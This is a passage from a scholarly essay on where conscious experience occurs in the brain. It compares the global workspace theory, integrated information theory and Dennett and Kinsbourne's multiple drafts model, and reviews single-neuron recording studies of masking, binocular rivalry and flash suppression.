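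He adds that small specialised groups of neurons must represent information explicitly before it can enter the workspace. This resembles Crick and Koch's requirement, which excluded the retina's representation of a face. The theory therefore combines specialised coding in the areas that supply information with distributed coding in the workspace that receives it.

The philosopher Ned Block doubts that broadcasting could ever explain experience. In *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, Block (2009) argues that broadcasting may be something consciousness does rather than what consciousness is. Neuroscientists might discover how a brain broadcasts a representation of red and still not know why that representation is conscious. To show why a theory can't just stipulate the answer, Block imagines one in which thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of levels is prime.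 Its defenders would have to explain what is special about prime numbers.

A functionalist can reply that broadcasting, unlike a prime number of levels, explains things that people associate with consciousness. It explains why they can report, remember and reason about what they see, and why they cannot do this with several unrelated things at once. If that left nothing about experience to explain, Block's question would have no further answer. Block thinks it obviously leaves out what it is like to see red. He prefers to say that experience is a biological state of the brain and to admit that nobody knows why that state feels as it does. His view leaves the same puzzle open, so it is not evidence that experience occurs outside the workspace.

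Lamme objects more specifically that if ignition combined everything a person knows into one conscious whole, knowing that two lines are equally long should stop them from looking unequal in an illusion, but it doesn't. Dehaene answers that a theory of consciousness only has to explain why some results of visual processing become conscious, not how the brain organises a visual scene. His theory can therefore attribute the illusion to the visual cortex, but it also attributes the unity of the scene to the visual cortex, and that unity was Lamme's reason for locating experience there.

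### Integrated information

Giulio Tononi proposed IIT in 2004. He and his colleagues start from features that they believe every experience has. An experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They then look for physical systems with corresponding features, considering only how the units in a system affect one another. Albantakis and colleagues describe a procedure for finding such systems:

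1. Choose a set of units and treat everything outside it as a fixed background.
2. Find the past state and the next state that the set's present state specifies most strongly.
3. Divide the set into parts, replace signals between the parts with random noise, and measure how much weaker this makes the connection to those states. Do this for every possible division and find the one that makes the least difference, allowing for the number of connections it could affect. The loss at this weakest point is the set's integrated information, φ<sub>s</sub>.
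4. Compare all sets that have units in common. Only the set with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> is a conscious system, which they call a complex.
5. For the units in the complex, and for combinations of them, work out which states they specify as causes and effects, and how these overlap. The resulting structure is the experience.

Φ ("big phi") is the sum of the integrated information of everything in that final structure. It is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is, while φ<sub>s</sub> determines which system has it.

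### Two units that copy each other

Two units, A and B, can illustrate integration in a simplified case. Each unit can be on or off, and at every step it copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. If noise replaces both links, each unit turns on or off at random, and each of the four possible next states has a probability of one quarter. The links therefore make the actual next state four times as likely, a difference of log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits.

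Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, considered two such pairs with no links between them. The four units together generate 4 bits, but they do not form one system, because each pair generates its 2 bits on its own and would do the same if the pairs were separated. Integrated information therefore depends on what a system loses when it is divided, not only on how much information it contains.

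The figure of 2 bits is not a value of Φ, and in the current formula even the calculation of φ<sub>s</sub> has several more steps. It includes a calculation for past states as well as next ones and uses the smaller result. It also multiplies the logarithm by the probability of the specified state. If each unit copies the other correctly only 75 percent of the time, the chance that both copy correctly is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the result is 0.5625 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5625 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.66. The unit of this weighted measure is the "ibit".

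Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that a system must also have alternatives to make a difference to itself. They measure the alternatives by −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability of the specified state, and φ<sub>s</sub> can't exceed this number. For the unreliable pair, the limit is about 0.83, so φ<sub>s</sub> remains 0.66. For the perfect pair, *p* is 1, so the limit and φ<sub>s</sub> are both zero. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, derived a general formula for rings of such units. For two units, it gives a maximum of about 0.75 ibits, when each copy is correct about 77 percent of the time.

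Calculating Φ also requires adding up the parts of the structure. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) contains this calculation for the perfect pair under the earlier version of IIT. Unit A specifies the past and next states of B, and B specifies those of A. These two "distinctions" and two relations contribute 1 each, giving a Φ of 4. Under the 2026 formula, the same pair is not a conscious system.

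In 2022, Albantakis and colleagues treated the nearly deterministic interactions between neurons in the cerebral cortex as a point in the cortex's favour. Mayner and colleagues now require alternatives, but they say that these can exist even when individual neurons are almost deterministic. If many detailed states of a group of neurons count as one state of the group, the group's next state may be uncertain even when each neuron's is not. The cortex may therefore still qualify, depending on how researchers divide it into units.

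### How connections might explain the experience of space

Φ depends much more on how units are connected than on how many there are. Albantakis and colleagues compared several networks of six units. In a ring where each unit copied the one before it with some errors, all six formed a complex, but Φ was only 7.65 ibits. In a network with more varied connections, Φ was 6,747 ibits. That network had 24 combinations of units with their own causes and effects, and more than 600,000 relations among them.

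IIT also uses such structures to explain what particular experiences are like. Its most developed example is the experience of space. A person can pick out countless regions of the visual field, and these regions overlap, contain one another and join to form larger regions. Andrew Haun and Tononi argued in 2019 that a grid of neurons with connections between neighbours has a structure of the same kind.

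In a row of three units, with A linked to B and B to C, A and B together specify something that cannot be divided without cutting a link, and so do B and C. These pairs overlap at B, just as two patches of the visual field can share a smaller patch. A and C have no direct link, so as a pair they specify nothing beyond what each specifies alone. In a large two-dimensional grid, every connected set of units corresponds to a region of space, and the sets overlap as the regions do. Much of the posterior cortex is wired roughly this way. A chain whose links all run one way has a structure with a direction, which is IIT's proposed basis for the feeling that time flows.

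Barrett and colleagues consider this a notable achievement and say that no other major theory explains these features of experience. The proposal connects a feature of experience to a feature of the brain in detail, but the regions of a sheet of paper overlap in the same way, and nobody thinks the paper experiences space. Proponents of IIT would answer that the regions of a grid, unlike those of the paper, have causes and effects within the grid. That answer relies on their claim that such structures are experiences, and the match with visual space supports this claim only if the match is hard to explain another way.

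### Can anyone calculate Φ for a brain?

According to IIT, a distributed code is not enough for experience, because its parts may not affect one another even if an experimenter can read it. A million unconnected neurons could carry a detailed picture of the friend's face, but they would not form a complex. Under IIT, locating experience therefore requires knowing how integrated different parts of the brain are.

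Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one, but a brain's next state usually also depends on earlier states, at least as researchers normally describe neural activity. In that case, the formulas have no definite result. They also require a search through every way of dividing the brain into units, time steps and states. So far, researchers have calculated Φ only for small artificial networks.

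Boly replies that researchers can calculate Φ exactly for small systems and approximate it for larger ones. Barrett and colleagues reject the word "approximation", because a brain has no well-defined value of Φ to approximate. They prefer "proxy", as when economists use national income as a guide to living standards. Boly's more persuasive reply is that some of IIT's predictions about wiring and experience, such as those about grids, do not require a value of Φ. But these predictions cannot show exactly where the boundary of a complex lies.

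Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raised a different problem in 2014. A large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than any brain, even if it did nothing. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid's experience would contain only empty space and never change, so a high Φ need not mean a rich conscious life. This answer makes the result less absurd, but it also weakens the claim that Φ measures how much consciousness a system has.

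### Three networks in three places

All three theories place conscious experience in a network rather than a single cell, but none spreads it over the whole brain. According to Lamme, the woman sees her friend's face because of loops within her visual cortex, and further loops through the frontal cortex allow her to report it.

Dehaene's workspace covers a much larger area, and he says equating the theory with claims about the prefrontal cortex is a common error. Still, the workspace neurons belong to an identifiable network, and information in the visual cortex becomes conscious only when it enters this network.

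IIT draws the sharpest boundary. In one of the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues examined, four units formed a slightly more integrated system than all six, so only those four were a complex, although all six continued to interact. They suggest that the whole brain is similarly integrated, but that a part of it, mainly in the posterior cortex, may be more so. That part would be the woman's conscious system. Her prefrontal cortex could constantly exchange signals with it without contributing directly to what she sees.

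### Busy neurons without experience

Some of the best evidence for the network position comes from deep sleep, when neurons remain active but experience often disappears. In *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness: An Update*, Tononi and Koch (2008) describe how cortical neurons early in the night fire at waking rates for about a second, fall silent for a tenth of a second or more, and then start again. People woken at this time often report no experience.

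Marcello Massimini and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the cortex and recorded the response from the scalp. In waking people, activity spread between areas in changing patterns for about 300 milliseconds. In early deep sleep, it stayed near the stimulated spot and ended within 150 milliseconds. If firing alone were enough for experience, the loss of experience in deep sleep would be puzzling. The results make more sense if neurons have to affect one another over some distance for experience to occur. However, the results concern the level of consciousness, not its contents, and they fit the workspace theory as well as IIT. They also fit O'Brien and Opie's account of dreamless sleep.

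The cerebellum is a more permanent example. It also represents things by patterns across its many neurons. If a distributed code were enough for experience, it would be hard to explain why the cerebellum isn't involved in consciousness.

IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of many similar modules with few connections between them. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six units in three strongly linked pairs, with weak links between the pairs. Dividing the network between the pairs changes very little, so each pair forms a separate complex with a low Φ. By the same reasoning, the cerebellum would break up into a great many tiny systems. Its indirect connections with the cerebral cortex would not make it part of the woman's main complex, because cutting them would change much less than cutting through the densely connected cortex.

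The other two theories can also account for the cerebellum. Signals in its outer layers run mostly in one direction, with little of the mutual excitation that Lamme's loops require. On the workspace theory, the cerebellum can be a specialised processor that sends results to the cortex but has no workspace neurons. The cerebellum is therefore good evidence that the kind of connection matters, but it doesn't show which kind. IIT offers the most detailed explanation, but it extends a result from six artificial units to tens of billions of neurons whose integrated information nobody has calculated.

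## The case against any exact location

Edwards, Zeki, Lamme, Dehaene and Tononi disagree about where the woman's experience of her friend's face occurs, but each of their theories implies that it occurs in some definite cell, area or network. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argued that the question has no right answer on a fine enough scale.

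### No finish line in the brain

Descartes believed that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain, before the immaterial mind could become aware of them. Hardly anybody believes this now, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many scientists still assume that a content becomes conscious when it arrives at some place or boundary in the brain. They call this imagined place the Cartesian theatre, and belief in it Cartesian materialism.

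The argument starts with timing. Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process light. Ernst Pöppel found that people press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner in response to a sound than to a light, which is roughly how long sound takes to travel 10 metres. So if someone claps 10 metres away, the sight and the sound should become available in the brain together. This calculation uses the button press as the point of arrival. But there are many possible points of arrival inside the brain, and the sight might reach one area before the sound and another area after it. If the observer is spread across all these areas, there is no single order of arrival for experience to follow.

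Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative is the multiple drafts model. Specialised processes all over the brain detect features such as shape, colour and movement at different times. Once a process has detected a feature, nothing has to detect it again for an inner audience. Some of the results affect speech, memory or action, and others fade without effect. Each detection has an exact time and place, but there is no further fact about which detections were conscious at a given moment. What people report depends partly on when a question or task probes the process. Dennett (1993), summarising the book *Consciousness Explained* (1991), denies that there is a single, definitive stream of consciousness, because the brain has no central headquarters. The model's name comes from a comparison with an author who keeps revising a text already circulating by email. If most readers respond to early drafts,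 it is arbitrary which version counts as the published one.

The model also distinguishes when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British troops fought in January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a truce. A commander in Calcutta who heard of the battle before the truce could still work out the true order from the dates on the letters. Similarly, a brain could register event B before event A and still represent A as earlier. This is another reason to doubt that Zeki's experiments on colour and motion show when people experience either.

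### The spot that changes colour

The main example is an illusion called colour phi, which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau reported in 1976. A red spot flashes on a screen, and about 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing a single spot that moves between the two places and abruptly turns green on the way. This is puzzling because the brain can't represent green until the green spot has appeared, and by then the moving spot should already have finished the red part of its journey.

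Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two explanations, one of which they call Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, which staged a false story for the public. On this account, the brain holds back the red spot until it has registered the green one, adds the movement in between, and only then produces an experience. The person correctly remembers what they experienced, but the experience itself was false.

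They call the other explanation Orwellian, after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites old records. In this explanation, the person experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green spot, with no movement between them. A fraction of a second later, the brain replaces the memory of this correct experience with a false memory of a moving spot.

Timing people's responses would not settle whether the Orwellian or the Stalinesque account is right. Suppose experimenters ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect people to press equally fast whether or not a green spot follows, and too fast for the brain to have delayed the experience by 200 milliseconds. That result would seem to favor the Orwellian account, but a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the red spot triggered the button press unconsciously, before the person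 experienced anything.

The people in the experiment can't settle the matter either, because they would remember a moving spot in both cases. According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, even a neuroscientist with perfect instruments couldn't settle it. In both accounts, the brain registers each spot and adds the movement at the same times and places. The accounts differ only in whether the brain adds the movement before or after the moment of consciousness, and Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no such moment.

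They say the same about masking. If a ring appears just after a disc and fits closely around it, people deny having seen the disc, yet they do better than chance when they guess whether there were two stimuli. They may never have experienced the disc, or they may have experienced it and forgotten. On the multiple drafts model, neither description is more accurate than the other.

### How much becomes indefinite?

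Several commentators thought that Dennett and Kinsbourne had denied the reality of consciousness, or had assumed that anything undetectable does not exist. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992) that experiences are real events in the brain, and that scientists can time and locate them within limits. They compared asking when a person becomes conscious of something to asking when the British Empire learned of the truce. The answer is some time between 24 December 1814 and mid-January 1815. Historians could discover the exact hour at which each official heard the news, but it would be arbitrary to choose one of those hours as the moment the Empire heard it.

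This argument is better than the one about undetectable differences because it gives a reason why there might be no fact to detect. On this view, an experience consists of many smaller events and does not exist apart from them.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *dennett on cartesian theater* (2007) calls it odd to draw general conclusions about the flow of experience from uncertainty over tenths of a second. Dennett and Kinsbourne had anticipated something like this objection. They said that the brain goes on revising its record of events for days, and that colour phi only makes this ordinary process easier to see. But revision over days does not make experience indefinite over days. By their own account, if someone remembers on Monday that a woman in a hat was at Sunday's party, and she was not there, that person did not experience her on Sunday.

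Even a few tenths of a second of uncertainty about when an experience began may leave a large uncertainty about where it occurred, because on Lamme's timetable activity can spread from V1 to the frontal cortex in that time. If there is no fact about when in that interval the woman began to see her friend, there may also be no fact about how far the signals had to travel before she did.

### Many small theatres

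O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism*, reply that experience can have many definite locations without having a central one. They note that Dennett had allowed that the brain's supposed medium of consciousness might be spread around. In their view, Cartesian materialism requires only that a content become conscious when the brain encodes it in a special kind of state. On their own theory, these states are stable patterns of activity, so the cortex contains a great many "minitheaters".

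They argue that Dennett relies on the dissociation thesis, their name for the assumption that a brain can explicitly represent something without the person being conscious of it. Without this assumption, a neuroscientist could tell the two accounts of colour phi apart. Suppose the visual cortex forms a stable pattern for a stationary red spot, then one for a stationary green spot, and then one for a moving spot that changes colour. The person must have experienced all three and forgotten the stationary green spot, so the Orwellian account is correct. Alternatively, activity left by the red spot might interfere with the network's response to the green one, so that the network settles directly into the pattern for a moving spot. In that case the person never experienced a stationary green spot, and the Stalinesque account is correct.

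The argument, as Dennett and Kinsbourne state it, needs the assumption. They accept that each act of representing has an exact time and place. If explicitly representing something is the same as experiencing it, then each experience also has an exact time and place, and the two accounts describe different events in the brain.

But O'Brien and Opie's test works only for someone who already accepts their theory. A neuroscientist who found a stable pattern for a stationary green spot would have shown that the brain represented one. The subject would still deny having seen it, and Dehaene would say that the pattern never reached the workspace. Dennett and Kinsbourne raise this objection against any proposed mark of consciousness, or "property K" as they call it. A property's clear onset alone gives no reason to think that experience begins with it. This objection does not depend on the dissociation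 thesis. O'Brien and Opie would have to support their theory with other evidence, such as the loss of particular kinds of experience after brain damage, and then infer from the theory what happens in colour phi.

Dennett and Kinsbourne also ask why people don't have a jumbled stream of experience if every local judgement in the brain were conscious by itself. O'Brien and Opie can reply that the judgements mostly agree because they concern the same scene. Exact timing is a harder problem for their theory. They don't say exactly what counts as stable, so the moment a pattern first becomes stable is as arbitrary as the moment when the Empire heard of the truce.

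Ignition in Dehaene's workspace would be a more serious problem for Dennett and Kinsbourne, who claim that no difference in function marks a boundary between unconscious and conscious events. There is such a difference if activity rises suddenly across a network and only then can a content affect speech, memory and planning together. Dennett and Kinsbourne did consider theories in which a content becomes conscious by crossing a threshold of activity. They objected that the timing of these crossings would not determine the order in which events seem to happen unless something in the brain detected the timing. This is a fair point about apparent order, but it doesn't show that the onset of an experience is indefinite. Whether the onset is sharp depends partly on whether brains have such a threshold, which is a question for experiments.

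### Can part of a brain see?

Dennett and Kinsbourne think it is a trap to ask when a person, as opposed to parts of the person's brain, became conscious of something. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker draw the same contrast for a different purpose. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that seeing, feeling and believing are things that people and other animals do. They think that saying a brain or part of a brain sees misuses the word "see", much as saying an engine drives to work would misuse "drive", and so the claim is not even false. On this view, if someone asks where the woman saw her friend, the correct answer is "in the street".

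Neuroscientists can reply that "an area in the temporal lobe sees faces" is shorthand for "activity there makes the person see faces." A watchmaker can ask which wheel moves the hour hand without believing that the wheel tells the time. Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate already fits this reply, because under that definition it is the person who is conscious when the neural system is in the right state.

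The reply defends the search for brain activity that is necessary or sufficient for an experience, but not the stronger claim that the experience occurs in the active tissue, or Edwards's claim that a single cell has the experience. But Bennett and Hacker's point about language does not refute these claims. People digest food, and it would be odd to say that a stomach has lunch, but digestion still takes place in the stomach and intestines. The ordinary use of the word "see" can't settle whether seeing is like digestion in this respect.

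### Different experiences, different places

In *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* (2023), the neuroscientist Biyu He doubts that the question of where experience occurs has one general answer. Crick and Koch began with vision because they expected all forms of consciousness to depend on similar mechanisms. Biyu He argues that seeing, remembering, willing and feeling an emotion may depend on different ones, and that the mechanisms vary even within vision.

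In one experiment that He describes, people looked at ambiguous pictures, such as the vase-or-faces drawing, and at altered versions with only one interpretation. The experimenters could decode what people saw from early visual cortex in both cases, but from the lower part of the prefrontal cortex only when the picture was ambiguous.

In another experiment, monkeys viewed partly hidden shapes. As the experimenters hid more of a shape, neurons in V4 fired less and distinguished the shapes less well. Neurons in the lower prefrontal cortex responded most when a moderate amount was hidden. Their activity peaked after 150 to 180 milliseconds. Activity in V4 then peaked a second time, and the V4 neurons distinguished the shapes better than they had at first. The prefrontal neurons may have sent V4 information about the shape.

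Past experience also affects recognition. People often cannot recognise a degraded black-and-white picture until they have seen the clear original, but can then recognise the degraded version for months. Recognising it takes about 800 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for a clear picture. Recordings show signals passing back and forth between distant networks from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the degraded picture appears.

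He concludes that researchers are unlikely to find neural correlates that stay the same in every context. The evidence clearly shows that the brain reaches an interpretation by different routes, but less clearly that the resulting experiences occur in different places. When a picture is hard to make out, the prefrontal cortex may help the visual cortex interpret it, in which case prefrontal activity would be a cause of the experience but perhaps not part of it. Even if He is right, each experience might still have an exact location, though not the same one for all of them.

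### A region in the space of patterns

Researchers may have been looking for the wrong kind of location. Smith (2026) suggests in *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* that a neural correlate may be a region in the space of possible activity patterns rather than a particular module or spot in the brain.

O'Brien and Opie used the same kind of space to explain why some colours look alike, and a brain with only three neurons shows how it works. The firing rate of each neuron is a distance along one axis, so the three rates together fix a point in an ordinary three-dimensional space. Suppose the neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second, when the woman sees three things:

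| What she sees | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Her friend's sister | 38 | 14 | 26 |
| A bus | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The points for the two sisters are about 5 units apart, and those for the friend and the bus are about 50 apart. Smith reviews evidence that distances of this kind in real brains often match how similar things look or sound to people. Firing rates also vary a little each time, so seeing the friend corresponds to a small cloud of points around (40, 10, 25). Small changes in individual neurons need not change the experience as long as the pattern stays inside the cloud.

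In all three rows, neuron C fires at the average of the rates of A and B. If this is always true while the woman is awake, all her brain's states lie on a flat sheet within the three-dimensional space. The state (40, 10, 70) is off the sheet, even though A and B are firing just as they do when she sees her friend. In real brains the sheets are usually curved and have more dimensions, but Smith finds the same general arrangement. Under anaesthesia, activity may shrink to a few repetitive states or lose its orderly structure.

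Working memory and planning movements also produce orderly, low-dimensional patterns, which are not always conscious. Smith therefore adds the condition that a disturbance such as Massimini's magnetic pulse should spread through the brain in a complex way. Smith leaves open whether all these features together are necessary or sufficient for experience.

Describing an experience as a region in this space still leaves the anatomical question of which neurons to include, because each axis corresponds to a neuron somewhere in the brain. If the woman sees her friend whenever A and B are firing at the right rates, whatever C is doing, then the region stretches along C's whole axis and C is not part of the correlate. Defenders of the posterior hot zone and of the workspace could both accept Smith's proposal and still disagree about whether the prefrontal neurons are like C.

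The orderliness that Smith emphasises makes this harder to find out. When all the states lie on the sheet, the rates of any two neurons determine the rate of the third, so any two of A, B and C predict what the woman sees. Recording from her brain could never show which pair her experience depends on. An experimenter would have to push the activity off the sheet, by changing the firing of one neuron while holding the other two steady, and see whether she still saw her friend.

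## Do single neurons follow what a person sees?

When the woman's friend comes into view, the light reaching her eyes and her experience change together. Experimenters separate them by using displays that keep the light the same, or nearly the same, while what a person sees changes. They can then check whether a neuron's firing changes with the light or with the experience.

### Hiding a picture from someone who is looking at it

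In backward masking, a second picture, called the mask, follows the first. People miss the first picture if the mask appears within about 50 milliseconds, according to *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007).

Flash suppression and binocular rivalry both show each eye a different picture. In flash suppression, the experimenter shows a face to one eye for about a second, then suddenly shows a house to the other eye while the face stays on. The person now sees only the house. In binocular rivalry, both pictures stay on for much longer. People see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a steady blend of the two, even though nothing on the screen changes.

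People often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of pictures if it appears 200 to 400 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink (*The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*).

### Comparing seen with unseen

The contrastive method compares brain activity when people see a stimulus with activity when they miss the same stimulus. But Stockart and colleagues point out that many masking experiments make a picture visible by delaying the mask, so seen and unseen trials also differ in what was on the screen.

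A more serious problem is that the comparison also picks up the experience's prerequisites, such as attention, and its consequences. In most experiments, a person who sees a face also decides that it was there, prepares an answer and presses a button.

No-report experiments try to remove the effects of reporting. Stockart and colleagues describe three kinds. Experimenters can show faces to people who are busy with another task and do not notice the faces. They then mention the faces and show them again, still without asking for a response. Experimenters can also infer what people see from involuntary eye movements or changes in the pupils. A third option is to vary the strength of a stimulus and assume that people perceive the stronger version more often.

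According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, researchers should ideally check such indirect signs against reports first. In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, for example, people reported faint faces in some parts of the screen and ignored identical faces in others. Researchers then used measurements of people's pupils and eyes to classify the ignored faces as seen or unseen.

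These methods do not remove everything that follows an experience, because people can recognise a face and think about it without being asked to. Negative results are also hard to interpret. If a difference between neural responses to seen and unseen faces disappears when people don't have to report what they see, it may have come from reporting, or it may have become too small to detect.

### Monkeys and the hidden face

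A neuron follows the percept if its firing changes with what the animal or person sees while the pictures stay the same. In the 1990s, Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report their percepts during rivalry. About 20 percent of the neurons in V1 followed the percept, compared with 60 to 90 percent in the inferior temporal cortex. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* places V4 and V5 between the two and reports that recordings showed no neurons that followed the percept in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to V1.

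These percentages make neurons in the inferior temporal cortex look like good candidates for the correlate of seeing a face. However, Hesse and Tsao (2020) noticed in *A new no-report paradigm* that the neurons' firing had changed less when the percept switched than when the experimenters switched the picture itself. The monkeys might sometimes have reported the wrong picture, or the neurons might have been responding partly to the picture the monkeys could not see.

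Hesse and Tsao showed monkeys two rivalling pictures, one of them a face, with a small spot in a different place on each. They trained the monkeys to keep looking at whichever spot they saw. A monkey that saw the face would normally see only the spot on the face, so its gaze indicated which picture it saw. When six people did the same task while also pressing buttons to report what they saw, their gaze matched their reports 93 percent of the time on average. The monkeys still had to act on what they saw, but they didn't have to judge whether the picture was a face.

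The experimenters recorded from two patches of the inferior temporal cortex that respond strongly to faces. In the earlier patch, 57 percent of 348 selective cells followed the percept, as did 73 percent of 210 in the later patch. A program could use the firing of many cells at once to identify which picture the monkey was seeing on a single trial, with an average accuracy of 78 percent. It could also detect the suppressed picture from the same cells.

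Suppose, for example, that a cell fires 40 times a second when the monkey sees a face, 20 times when a face is present but suppressed, and 10 times when there is no face. A receiving neuron with a threshold of 30 would fire only when the monkey sees the face, while one with a threshold of 15 would fire whenever a face is in front of the monkey's eyes. A single real cell is too noisy to signal these differences reliably, but a large group of cells can.

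Hesse and Tsao conclude that the neural correlate in this region is a pattern of activity across the population, not a subset of cells that match experience perfectly. The cells show a form of mixed selectivity in which the percept and the stimulus both affect the same cell.

### Recognised and missed pictures in the human temporal lobe

Unlike monkeys, people can describe what they see. *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition* (Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues, 2008) reports a masking experiment with five epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells occur. Each picture appeared for 33, 66, 132 or 264 milliseconds before the mask, and patients pressed a key to show whether they had recognised the picture. Of the 440 units recorded, 68 responded to at least one picture.

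One neuron responded to pictures of the World Trade Center. When the picture was shown for 66 milliseconds, the patient recognised it in three of eight trials. The neuron fired five to eight spikes in each of those three trials and none in the other five. For 29 responses, the patient recognised the picture in exactly half the trials at one duration, so the experimenters could compare recognised and unrecognised trials with identical displays. Firing was clearly higher when the patient recognised the picture.

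Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe these responses as "all-or-none", but the neurons as a group were less consistent than the best examples. For the median neuron, a randomly chosen recognised trial would have more spikes than a randomly chosen unrecognised one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The patients reported whether they recognised a picture, not whether they saw anything, so some may have seen an unfamiliar blur with hair and eyes on trials when the neuron stayed silent.

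These neurons began to fire about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which makes it doubtful that they produce the experience. Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses*, note that direct signals from the inferior temporal cortex would arrive much earlier. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think that recognition has happened by then, and that the cells link what a person has perceived to long-term memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* also argues that the firing reflects awareness for the purposes of memory and does not imply that the region takes part in conscious vision. If so, these neurons follow the percept closely because their firing depends on it.

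### Firing without seeing

Neurons in the medial temporal lobe can respond to a picture even when the person does not see it. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used the attentional blink with pictures chosen because they made particular neurons fire. They recorded from 2,735 neurons; Stockart and colleagues list the number of patients as 21. Neurons still responded to their preferred picture when the patient missed it, but the response was weaker and later, and its spikes were more spread out in time. The difference between seen and unseen pictures was greatest towards the front of the medial temporal lobe.

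Some of the activity evoked by unseen pictures lasted several hundred milliseconds, too long to be just a brief first wave of signals. Reber and colleagues argue that the correlate of consciousness is a precise pattern of spikes, not simply whether the neurons are active. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the attentional blink may leave more processing intact than masking does, which could explain why the neurons in the 2008 experiment so often stayed silent. People normally answer after the stream of pictures has ended, so some may have seen the second target briefly and then forgotten it. Dennett and Kinsbourne would deny that there is always a fact about whether a person saw the target and forgot it or never saw it.

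### Lateral occipital cortex

Until recently, nearly all human recordings of this kind came from the medial temporal and frontal lobes, which doctors can reach with deep electrodes. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) recorded from a region nearer the back of the brain that is important for recognising objects. They placed five 96-electrode arrays in four epilepsy patients.

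Three of the patients viewed a picture of a face and a picture of a place under flash suppression. Sometimes the face appeared first and the place then suppressed it, and sometimes the reverse, but both kinds of trial ended with the same two pictures, one for each eye. Of the 36 selective neurons that the researchers could test, 23 (64 percent) followed the percept when their preferred picture came into view. In a partly different test of what happened when a face disappeared from view, 11 of 16 neurons followed the percept. The rest did not meet the criterion, although a neuron that did not follow the percept for this pair of pictures might do so for another.

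Even the neurons that followed the percept did so incompletely. When flash suppression brought the preferred picture into view, 35 of the 36 responded more weakly than when the experimenters physically replaced one picture with the other. Vanhoyland and colleagues contrast these graded responses with the more binary ones in the medial temporal lobe. Reporting cannot explain the results, because the patients did not report anything during this experiment. They did not need to, since earlier tests had confirmed that they saw nothing of the suppressed picture.

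The masking experiment is harder to interpret. Stockart and colleagues write in one part of their review that a program could identify the category of unseen pictures from these neurons, and in another that it could do so only for seen pictures. According to the original paper, the program failed in every array when the mask came 16 or 32 milliseconds after the picture, but at longer delays it could identify some pictures that counted as unseen.

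Vanhoyland and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that patients had seen some of these pictures and misclassified them. A picture counted as unseen if the patient named the wrong category or gave no answer, and patients made mistakes even at the longest delays, where healthy people made almost none. The researchers also cite the failure to decode pictures at the shortest delays, but this is weaker evidence, because a mask that follows this soon may interrupt the neurons' response before it carries enough information to decode. The experiment therefore does not settle whether a picture can be identified from these neurons' activity when the patient truly does not see it.

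Neurons in two of the arrays responded more strongly when patients saw the picture than when they did not. This difference began before the neurons' firing distinguished one kind of picture from another, so the early extra firing could not have been the experience of a face in particular, though it may have been a step towards it.

### When does a neuron know first?

Rivalry is especially useful for studying what comes before an experience, because the switch begins inside the brain. In *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues (2018) asked nine patients to release a button as soon as the picture they were seeing began to change. The patients then did the same task during a replay of the sequence, in which one picture actually faded into the other on the screen for both eyes.

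Of 402 units in the medial temporal lobe, 75 were selective for at least one picture. Units that changed their firing around a switch began to do so on average 1,072 milliseconds before the report during rivalry and 455 milliseconds before it during the replay. In the replay, the neurons were responding to a change on the screen, and the patient then needed time to notice it and release the button. If reporting took equally long during rivalry, the neurons' activity began about 600 milliseconds before the patient started to see the new picture.

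However, rivalry switches are often patchy, and patients may simply have taken longer to report them. Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues reply that a general delay should have affected all the neurons, but some neurons in the medial temporal lobe had the same timing in both conditions. So did neurons in an area involved in planning movement, though only one patient had electrodes there.

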